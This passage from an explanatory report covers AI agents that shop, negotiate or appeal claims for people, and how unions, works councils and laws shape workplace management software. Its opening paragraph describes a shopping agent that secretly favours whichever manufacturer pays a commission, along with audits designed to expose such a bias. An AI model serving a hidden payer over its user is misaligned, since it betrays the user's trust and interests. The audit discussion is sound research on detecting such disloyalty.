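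The provider could accept a legal duty to put Bob first, accept limited duties by contract, or disclaim all responsibility and leave him with the risk. A duty of loyalty could attract customers, though disclaiming responsibility may look safest to the provider. Participants at the workshop suggested independent audits and simulated purchases to check whether a provider keeps its promise. One such test would repeat Bob's request after moving the commission to another manufacturer, and would show that the agent isn't loyal if its recommendation switched to that manufacturer too.

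### Paying for the tools

Counterforce is free to use because the National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania fund it. Sheer Health, a company that explains medical bills, answers questions for free but charges patients who want it to contest a denial for them. Fees suit large claims better than small ones. For example, if a company keeps 20% of what it recovers and spends $100 of staff time on each case, it loses money on any claim below $500, even if it always wins.

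Data pooling is harder to fund because people benefit whether or not they contribute. A disclosure law, for example, helps even drivers who never gave FairFare any trip data. Suppose a tool costs $200,000 a year and would bring 10,000 drivers $50 each, or $500,000 in total. It is worth building, but each driver does best if the others pay. Union dues can solve this problem, and so can a grant for as long as the funder stays interested. Commissions from sellers could fund a shopping agent, but they would create the conflict of interest that a loyal agent is supposed to avoid.

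### Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity

A shopping agent is of little use if shops can block it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon alleged that the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent, in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from the site.

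Amazon raised security concerns and argued that the assistant might not find users the best price or product. It also had a financial interest, because outside agents can bypass advertisements and sponsored listings. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the user had accessed the site, with the assistant's help. MediaPost's *Appeals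 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon on September 10. The assistant may therefore shop on Amazon while the case continues in the district court.

EFF (2026) had argued in a brief to the appeals court that letting website owners police the tools people use would undermine competition. The ruling helps such tools, but it covers only the anti-hacking laws. Amazon can still sue over its terms of service, and the court did not order the company to make its site work with agents. A more independent agent, or one whose servers contact Amazon directly, might also lose a similar case. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents through the user's own computer, which would also suit agent advocates. The court's reasoning might also protect an interpreter who uses a tool to copy her schedule from her employer's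 website, though her contract could still forbid it.

### Negotiating against a stronger model

An agent that gains access may have to negotiate against a more capable one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

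For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice a disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices, so users could not easily make up for a weak model with better instructions. The participants were colleagues trading household goods, and a company bargaining for profit might exploit a weak agent more.

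Weak agents may lose their users more money when they sell than when they buy. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and houses in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, but received 7% to 14% less as sellers. A worker negotiating her pay is selling her labour, so if the same pattern held for wages, a weak agent could lose her more than it would lose a shopper. The weaker models tested, such as GPT-3.5, are now very old.

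More recent models still differ in how often they accept unprofitable contracts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. A simple program that checks the profit before an agent signs could prevent these losses.

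Stronger models did not always get better deals from other companies' models. When selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the gains, while Google's best model kept 48%. Someone choosing an agent therefore cannot judge it by general ability alone.

The biggest influence on the split was how patient the prompt told each agent to be. It explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Standard bargaining theory also predicts a large effect. Suppose two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was. The side that makes the first offer gets

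share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ measures its own patience and δ₂ the other side's. If an employer and a worker both have a δ of 0.95, the employer gets 51% by offering first. If the worker needs the money for rent and her δ is 0.8, the employer gets 83%.

A worker could tell her agent to bargain as if her δ, a measure of patience, were 0.95. Liang and Xu found that choosing this setting well can raise the owner's payoff, because an agent's stated patience need not match its owner's. But in their experiment, both agents knew each other's stated patience and took it as true. An employer might not believe the agent, and the worker would be worse off if the talks dragged on.

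### What a buyer's agent gives away

Agents can also reveal how much their users would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers whose maximum price ranged from $50 to $500. In one version, the prompt stated the maximum and ordered the agent to keep it secret. In the other, the prompt gave no figure and only described the customer, for example as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. A separate model then read the conversation and estimated the customer's maximum:

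estimate = a + b × true maximum

With the secret figure, the estimate rose by only $21 for each extra $100 a customer was willing to pay (b = 0.21). With the description, it rose by the full $100 (b = 1.00), although individual estimates were still off by $48 on average. Deleting details such as the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcript lowered b only to 0.93, because the agent's questions still revealed what the customer would pay. For example, the student's agent asked whether a better pair was really worth another $40.

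Telling the agent to keep quiet about money would not solve this, because the agent reveals the information by shopping as the customer would. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an anonymising intermediary, rotating customer profiles, or combining many people's requests, but each option makes the agent's advice less personal.

The evidence is limited because Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part and the researchers decided how much each customer would pay. The seller also had a fixed price list and did not use the estimates, so nobody paid more because of the leak. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that knew the other side's preferences understood them but did not reliably get better deals. A seller could avoid that weakness by feeding the estimates into ordinary pricing software.

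### When both sides have tools

Hospitals and insurers already use software against each other, and appeal tools let patients use it too. In a standard economic model of contests, the side that produces more argument is more likely to win. Suppose $10,000 is at stake and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages submitted. Each side keeps writing until another page would cost more than it adds to its expected winnings.

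| Cost of a page (patient / insurer) | Pages written (patient / insurer) | Combined cost | Patient's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 / $10 | 40 / 160 | $3,200 | 20% |
| $10 / $10 | 250 / 250 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $1 / $1 | 2,500 / 2,500 | $5,000 | 50% |

A tool that cuts the patient's cost of writing a page from $40 to $10 raises her chance of winning from 20% to 50%. She is better off even though she spends more, but the two sides together spend an extra $1,800 fighting over the same money. If better software then cuts both sides' costs to $1 a page, neither side gains, but they write ten times as many pages, all of which somebody has to read.

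The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the merits of the claim. A doctor who checks the medical record against the policy has little reason to care how long the submissions are. If that doctor decides the appeal, the tool helps mainly by bringing valid claims forward, and the insurer gains little by replying at length. But the tool also makes weak appeals easier to write. If the number of appeals grows faster than the number of reviewers, patients with good cases will wait longer for care.

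Pooled data is less likely to start this kind of contest, because a platform cannot cancel out drivers' records by producing more documents. The platform can publish its own figures, as Uber did for its share of fares, which gives everyone more evidence. If both sides had equally good negotiating agents, neither would lose money because of a weaker model. The agents would not make the two sides equally patient, though, so the worker who needs money for rent would still get only 17% of the gains.

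## What unions have won in contracts

A union can help such a worker hold out longer by giving her strike pay. If that raised her patience (δ) from 0.8 to 0.95, the employer's share would fall from 83% to 51%. A strike also costs the employer money every day it lasts. Unions have long used this leverage to negotiate pay and hours, and some now use it to negotiate over the software that sets them. The terms they win go into a collective agreement, which binds the employer. If the employer breaks it, the union can usually file a complaint, called a grievance, and take it to an arbitrator, a neutral person whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept.

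### Which clauses reach the objective

A union can ask for limits at any stage, from the choice of software to the warning letters it generates. Some clauses change what the software is set to optimize, while others only help workers deal with the results.

| Clause | Example | Effect on the software's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on targets or settings | No target above 100 items an hour | Direct |
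| Limit on data | No tracking of toilet breaks | Partial, because managers cannot score what nobody records |
| Payment for each use | Extra pay whenever the software cancels a shift late | Indirect, through the buyer's costs |
| Job guarantee or severance | Retraining for anyone the software replaces | Indirect, through the buyer's costs |
| Notice and bargaining | Six months' warning before a new system starts | None by itself, but the union gains time to ask for other settings |
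| Access and correction | A worker can see her score and fix errors | None |
| Human review, or a ban on discipline by algorithm | A manager must decide on every warning | None, though missing the target becomes less dangerous |

A warehouse picker's score might fall because she spent ten minutes helping a new colleague. A right to correct her data could restore her score and save her from a warning, but the software would still raise everyone's target the next month. A fixed target would protect even pickers who never check their data.

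A payment clause can change the software's behaviour even if the union knows nothing about its settings. In the call-centre example, the company gains $1,000 (g) by cancelling an evening's shifts and bears a fifth (s) of a patient's $10,000 loss (h). If the contract makes it pay the interpreters an amount c for each cancelled evening, its agent cancels only when the chance of harm is

p < (g − c)/(s·h)

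With no payment, the cut-off is 0.5. A payment of $600 lowers it to 0.2, and a payment of $800 lowers it to 0.1, which is also the cut-off for an agent that counts the patient's whole loss. Patients would therefore benefit from a clause that the interpreters negotiated for themselves. A share of the company's overall profit would make the interpreters richer but would not lower the cut-off, because the decision that earns the most before the company shares its profit still earns the most afterwards.

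### What union members report

Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members about their contracts in January and February 2025. He reported for Equitable Growth in March 2026 that 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, about 20% thought it had none, and 42% did not know. Roughly two-thirds of the members who could answer therefore reported a clause, and most of those who did reported only one or two.

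The most common clause, reported by 23% of members, required employers to notify workers before introducing new tools. 18% said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% had a right to correct it. The report's summary lists the right to see the data as the rarest clause, but its main text lists the right to correct it. Both could be true if the two figures round to 12%, and the difference would be too small to matter.

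Survey respondents chose from six contract clauses, all about notice, data or disputes. Only one, a limit on data collection, restricts what the software can measure. The survey did not cover targets, late-cancellation pay or job guarantees, so it cannot show how many contracts affect the software's objective.

Among members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one of these clauses, compared with 36% of those whose union last negotiated in 2024 or 2025. Many contracts have long had terms on new technology in general, which may explain why the clauses were already common in older contracts. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) catalogues both long-standing and new technology clauses from more than 175 agreements, after a review of over 500.

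Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, as were those whose union had invited members to bargaining sessions. Both links remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, union and personal characteristics. They fit the idea that leverage helps unions win clauses, though members who attend bargaining sessions are also more likely to know what is in the contract.

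Union members covered by these clauses were more likely to say that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs and had a say in how their employer used technology. This is only a correlation. A well-organised union might both win clauses and keep its members informed, and members who take an interest in such tools are more likely to know that a clause exists. Rights to notice, explanation, access and correction were associated with a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection and rights to dispute decisions were not, even though they restrict the employer more. Members' sense of influence may therefore be a poor measure of how much a clause achieves.

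Across the nine industries that Hertel-Fernandez could compare, union members were, if anything, less likely to be covered by a clause where workers were more exposed to these tools. Retail workers, for example, reported high exposure, but retail contracts were among the least likely to have a clause. The ranking is rough because some industries had very few respondents, including leisure and hospitality, which had 27. Black and Hispanic members reported clauses more often than White members did, which may partly offset their greater exposure to monitoring.

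### Hotel housekeepers and the room app

Hotel housekeepers used to work from a paper list and choose the order of their rooms. Then hotels introduced an app that assigned them one room at a time and put VIP guests' rooms first, wherever they were. Housekeepers ended up pushing heavy carts back along corridors they had just left, according to *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), an article about a report by their union.

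Suppose ten rooms stand in a row, five metres apart, and a VIP is due in room 10. The app sends the housekeeper to room 1, then to room 10, then back to room 2 to finish the rest, so she pushes the cart 120 metres. If she could see the whole list, she would start at room 10 and work backwards, which would get the VIP's room ready sooner and cut the distance to 45 metres. The app doesn't account for the weight of the cart because no housekeepers helped to set its objective.

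In 2018, when contracts for nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, UNITE HERE demanded a single procedure for all new technology instead of bargaining over each product separately. Employers must give the union up to six months' notice, explain what the system does, and negotiate before they start using it. The clause covers technology that changes or replaces jobs, and any jobs the technology creates stay in the union. The employer pays for training, and displaced workers have a right to severance and to return if jobs reopen.

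Hotels resisted, and the union's president at the time said technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas and in a strike at Marriott. About a quarter of the union's members had these rights by the end of 2019, and about two-thirds have them now.

The union reports several results. Las Vegas housekeepers collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rooms, which changed how the system works as well as how managers use it. Delivery drivers at a large technology company got coaching and joint reviews of their routes instead of discipline based on monitoring. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending they still had to do. Arbitrators awarded them the largest sums in the union's history, and the machines stopped being profitable. As with the payment clause above, the employer's own costs changed its decision.

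The union chose to publicise these successes and gives no comparison with hotels that lack the clause. Injury rates before and after housekeepers regained control of their routes would be better evidence, since housekeeping has the worst injury record in the industry. Still, the housekeepers' case is an example of affected workers changing a system's instructions.

In his Senate testimony, Aramayo of UNITE HERE asked Congress to make such agreements easier to win. He also asked for rules against bias, more transparency, and public money for training, which suggests that even a union with strong technology clauses does not think contracts are enough.

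### Politico's unedited summaries

Journalists at Politico won their first contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would substantially affect jobs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

That year Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also offered paying subscribers a tool that produced 500-word policy reports citing its journalists' work. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had not given proper notice and that no editor had checked either product, though both contained errors. Management said it respected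 the decision but added that "we must adapt quickly", in a statement quoted by Press Gazette.

After further talks in 2026, Politico agreed to close the report tool and never revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The agreement also protected readers, who were not party to the contract but share the journalists' interest in accuracy. Today's better models might make fewer mistakes, but Politico would still have to give notice and bargain.

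The ruling took 15 months, although the notice period was only 60 days. If the only penalty is having to close the product, an employer may do better to launch it and deal with the dispute afterward. Unions could reduce this incentive by negotiating a daily penalty or a right to suspend the product during a dispute.

### Synthetic actors and studio savings

AI became a major bargaining issue in Hollywood in 2023, when writers struck for 148 days and actors also went on strike. The deal that ended the writers' strike covered AI, among other subjects (DLA Piper, 2023). In 2026 the writers' and actors' unions each signed a four-year contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios.

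The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was particularly worried about "synthetics", AI-generated characters such as the well-known Tilly Norwood that look human but are not recognisable as any real person. Before the talks, observers expected the union to demand a payment equal to a human actor's wage whenever a studio used a synthetic. If an actor cost $10,000 and a synthetic $2,000, this payment would raise the synthetic's total cost to $12,000, and the studio would use it only if it made the film at least $2,000 more valuable than the actor would.

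Studios rejected this "Tilly tax". They told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that their use of synthetics was still hypothetical, and they are generally reluctant to write rules for technology without an established use. *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (Association of Talent Agents, 2026) sets out the agreed terms. Producers say they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain. They must also show that the synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica, an AI copy of a real actor, who has rights to consent and pay.

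The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the clause's effect depends heavily on the arbitrator and the damages. In the example, a studio that uses a synthetic just to save money gains $8,000. If the most it could lose were the actor's $10,000 fee, the clause would deter it only if the chance of losing the case were above 80%. If damages could reach $40,000, a chance above 20% would be enough. Under the contract, damages are not necessarily limited to the actor's fee, which makes the clause much stronger. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator also expects the process to take about a month, a delay that a busy production may want to avoid.

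Other terms deal with replicas of real people:

- From July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a new film into another language.
- If a studio uses a replica that it did not create itself, it must pay at least the standard day rate.
- Studios may not use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The last of these protects the union's leverage, since a strike would cost studios little if copies of the strikers could keep working.

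Neither SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, nor the WGA, the writers' union, won a guaranteed share of the money from AI training. If a studio is paid to let an outside company train a commercial AI system on its films, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if the union asks, discuss the licence, including payment to actors "if any". A studio that trains its own model would not trigger this clause. The WGA kept its 2023 protections and gained a similar right to notice and discussion when studios license scripts for AI training.

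SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted, so about 17% of eligible members voted for it. Critics within the union warned that studios would face little constraint. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union cannot strike over synthetics until 2030. If studios start using them widely in 2027, actors will have to rely on arbitration for three years.

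### Employers' objections

Canadian employers have often refused to discuss AI clauses, usually because the technology changes too quickly. In talks that began in October 2025, the staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked for AI to be added to the contract's existing terms on technological change, a joint committee, and a clause requiring the institute to disclose AI monitoring and have a person review AI decisions on hiring and discipline. A manager there told Phan Nay (*Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, 2026) that the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording. The union was not convinced, but it had other priorities and dropped the proposals.

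AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to write rules for a particular product that may be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker objection to a procedure such as UNITE HERE's, which doesn't depend on what the product does. Film technicians in British Columbia have a contract that defines AI and requires consultation before an employer uses it. Much of its wording dates from 2023, and their representative says it still works but needs updating. Another way to deal with rapid change is to require regular meetings about AI during the life of the agreement, as SAG-AFTRA's television animation contract did (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that animation performers approved new four-year contracts in October 2026.

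The studios' wish for longer contracts is also hard to reconcile with the argument about speed. If nobody can predict AI a year ahead, a union takes a large risk by agreeing not to strike for four years.

Cost is a more serious objection. If new software would save a hotel $20,000 a month, six months' notice could cost it $120,000, and some of that might otherwise have gone to wages or lower prices. Employers can reduce the loss by giving notice while they are still comparing vendors, when changes are cheapest. Early bargaining can also reveal expensive mistakes, such as an app that makes housekeepers walk further than necessary.

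Many employers also believe management has the right to choose equipment, because managers answer for the results. That argument is strongest for software that affects only the business, such as a program that orders towels. It is weaker for software that sets workers' hours or pace, which unions have always negotiated.

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union made a modest request for notice whenever hospitals expected to use AI. Provincial law bars hospital workers from striking, so a board of arbitrators writes the disputed terms when talks fail. On August 17, 2026, a three-member board refused the request in a decision covering 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) explains that the board considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI.

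This reasoning may still help the union, because the hospitals will find it harder to argue later that AI falls outside the article. But a clause written for older machines may not require notice when the union needs it. If the clause applies only when jobs are at risk, for example, a hospital could, without telling anyone, install software that times nurses' tasks. The union wanted notice at the planning stage, when the hospital could still choose another product or other settings.

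Staff at the University of Toronto got a compromise after preparing to strike in autumn 2026. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, describes a "letter of intent" that recognises the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor AI's effects on office work. The letter does not give the 6,100 staff outright protection. A union negotiator called it a first gain and said the issue would come up again.

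Canada's largest public-sector union has drawn up much stronger demands for its negotiators. It wants to ban software that recognises emotions, the collection of biometric data, and the use of AI in discipline and dismissal. It also wants to stop employers from using AI to do union members' work. These are opening positions, and employers have not agreed to them as a package.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

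Even strong contracts reach few workers. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union. If 38% of those members have a clause on automated management, such clauses cover roughly 4% of all employees, though the true figure may be higher because so many members did not know whether they had one. Hertel-Fernandez therefore recommends public rules for workplaces without unions, as well as more organising.

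Competition also limits what a union can win from one employer. Suppose a scheduling clause costs a hotel $2 a room per night, and its rivals have no such clause. Guests can compare prices online, so the hotel may lose bookings and its staff may lose shifts. If every hotel in the city has to pay the $2, none of them loses business to another because of the clause.

Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry. American unions normally negotiate with one employer at a time, and only after winning support in that workplace. In some proposals, unions would negotiate with an association of employers, and the government would extend the result to every company in the industry. In others, a board of worker, employer and public representatives would set minimum standards. Either arrangement could require even companies with no union members to give two weeks' notice of schedules, or extra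 pay for late cancellations.

The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers during technological change, and that sectoral bargaining can help. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. Easier organising would help workers who want a union, but it would not by itself stop competition from non-union companies.

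Hollywood already has something close to a sectoral system. The major studios negotiate together, so none can undercut the others by agreeing to weaker rules on synthetic actors. But group bargaining can also spread defeats, as in Ontario, where hospitals negotiate together and one unfavourable decision left workers at all 57 without the notice clause. Industry-wide terms can also be too vague for a particular workplace. A sectoral agreement would probably work better as a minimum, with local unions free to negotiate details such as the order in which an app assigns rooms.

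Such an agreement could cover Valerus even if the organising campaign at LanguageLine failed. The hospital patients she interprets for would benefit only when their interests matched hers, for example in having longer pauses between calls. If patients wanted more interpreters available at night and interpreters wanted fewer night shifts, the union would represent the interpreters.

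## Consultation rights, works councils and the law

A union has to win a say over software through bargaining, and may have to win it again when the contract expires. In some countries, the law gives employees a say even without bargaining. In much of Europe, a firm's employees elect a works council, which has legal rights against the employer. American law mostly just requires employers to tell workers about certain systems.

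### Informed, consulted or asked for consent

These rights vary in strength. An employer with a duty to inform must tell workers about a system but can ignore their reply. An employer with a duty to consult must hear their views before deciding, but still makes the decision. If the law requires consent, the employer can't go ahead until the workers' representatives agree or a neutral body settles the dispute.

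Take a call centre whose new scheduler will save it €100,000 over the life of the contract. The staff want the program to look for volunteers before it cancels anyone's shift. Reworking the finished product would cost the employer k = €30,000, and fewer resignations would save it e = €10,000. An employer that only has to inform its staff may never find out about e. Consultation can bring it to light, but the employer would still lose €20,000 by agreeing, so it will probably refuse. An employer that needs consent has to compare the change with losing the system altogether, and it will accept whenever

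k − e < V

where V is the value of the system to the employer, here €100,000. It agrees to look for volunteers and keeps €80,000 of the savings.

The same formula explains why employers dislike consent rules. Representatives could withhold consent until the employer makes a change that costs it €90,000 and is worth only €20,000 to the staff, and the employer would still be better off agreeing.

| Law | What the employer must do | Position in December 2026 |
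|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk workplace systems | Inform | Applies from December 2027 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment decisions | Inform | In force since January 2026 |
| California law on warehouse quotas | Inform, and keep quotas from cutting into breaks | In force since 2022 |
| EU directive on informing and consulting employees | Consult on major changes to how work is organised | In force, but not for the smallest firms |
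| EU Platform Work Directive | Consult on automated systems | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| German Works Constitution Act | Obtain consent for monitoring technology | In force since 1972 |

### What a German works council can block

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Large employers usually have one, but most small firms don't, because nobody has organised an election. A works council is separate from a union and cannot call a strike.

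A German works council's main power over software comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" broadly, so equipment capable of monitoring, such as a program that logs every call or scanned item, counts even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a blood-donation service's Facebook page, because visitors could post comments there about individual staff.

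However, the employer must be able to access the data. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed.

If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's ruling takes the place of an agreement. The works council therefore cannot keep a product out forever, but it can make the employer negotiate and wait. It can also ask a court to stop an employer that switches the system on without the council's agreement.

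Section 87 also requires the employer to get the council's agreement on when the working day starts and ends, and on temporary cuts to normal hours. A German call centre with a works council could not have told Valerus at the end of a Thursday shift that her Friday was now unpaid, unless the council had accepted that cut or a rule allowing it. For a scheduling program, this matters more than the monitoring rule because it limits what the program may do with people's hours.

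Job applicants get some indirect protection because the council must agree to any guidelines for selecting staff, including those an employer draws up with AI. But applicants have no vote, and the council answers to current employees.

A council of warehouse workers may struggle to judge a vendor's forecasting model. Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee. For software that isn't AI, the council must first show that it needs help.

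### The limits at Deutsche Telekom

Portside's *‘Constantly Monitored’*, a reposted article on surveillance at work, describes protections that workers have won at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company. The company may not use an algorithm to dismiss anyone without human involvement, and managers may not use data from digital monitoring to discipline or dismiss an individual. The company may collect AI-based performance data only for groups of at least five employees. It has also agreed not to use AI to gather certain personal information, such as employees' political opinions.

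The ban on discipline takes away much of the threat behind a target, and the group rule makes it harder to break the ban quietly. But averages can give individuals away if groups overlap. Say that Anna and four colleagues handle an average of 60 calls a day, and that the same four colleagues with Farid instead of Anna average 56. Then

Anna's calls − Farid's calls = 5 × (60 − 56) = 20

A manager who sees both averages knows that Anna handles 20 more calls a day than Farid. A works council could prevent this by insisting on fixed groups, a detail an outside expert might spot. The group rule also leaves the company free to push the whole group to work faster.

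### An experiment in three German firms

There is little direct evidence on how giving workers a say affects a system's design. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The experiment simulated an algorithmic management system whose design could be altered to affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one that, in their view, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

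The participants judged the gains themselves, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. A simulation also cannot show whether output holds up or sick leave falls over a year of real use. Three firms are a very small sample, and they come from a country where managers are used to negotiating with works councils. Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries. A company with 20 plants could run a stronger test by installing the same system in all of them, consulting staff beforehand in ten chosen at random, and comparing output, injuries and resignations a year later.

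Still, the result suggests that some changes help workers at little or no cost to the firm. In the call-centre example, these are changes for which e is at least as large as k, and an employer has reason to make them as soon as it hears about them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for consultation than for a veto. A veto matters mainly when a change would help workers at the employer's expense, and an experiment that ends in a design both sides like provides little evidence about those cases.

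### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. It covers about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an analysis by two Human Rights Watch researchers, sets out the directive's main requirements. A platform that controls people's work must treat them as employees unless it can prove otherwise. It must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. It must also consult workers' representatives before changing its systems.

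Under an EU directive, gig workers can ask for human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Only people in an employment relationship have the right to consultation. A self-employed courier can ask why the platform suspended her, but it has no duty under the directive to consult anyone on her behalf before it changes the rules. The presumption of employment therefore determines who has a collective say. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is misclassified as an independent contractor, which would be more than eight million people.

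In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, giving them less access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. If riders' representatives had been consulted on that rule in advance, they could have pointed out that it applied regardless of why riders were absent.

A survey from outside the EU suggests that human review matters too. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. The figures are based on workers' own accounts, and they do not show how often human managers would have made the same mistake.

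Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported on the news site EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

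The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in writing EU directives into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive protecting whistle-blowers. A fine of that size is small for a national government, and none of the money would go to couriers left unprotected by a similar delay.

Germany's delay matters partly because of subcontracting in food delivery, which *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes as a structural problem in the industry. The Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. A ban would also help with consultation, because a subcontractor's works council can negotiate only with the subcontractor, which may have no control over the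 app that assigns the deliveries.

The digital-rights group EFF points out that the directive is not self-enforcing and that workers are rarely in a position to take on their employers alone. A right to see how a system works is also much less useful to a union with nobody who can read the files. EFF recommends *Negotiating the Algorithm*, a manual by Ben Wray for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which urges unions to learn to analyse the logs of management software themselves. Unions could also build tools like UberCheats, an app that compared the mileage Uber paid for with the distance a driver had covered.

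### The AI Act at work

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms, but it requires less of them. It classes many AI systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff as high-risk. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that the Act puts fewer duties on organisations that use these systems than on the companies that provide them. Employers must inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight, but they do not have to negotiate or change anything if workers object.

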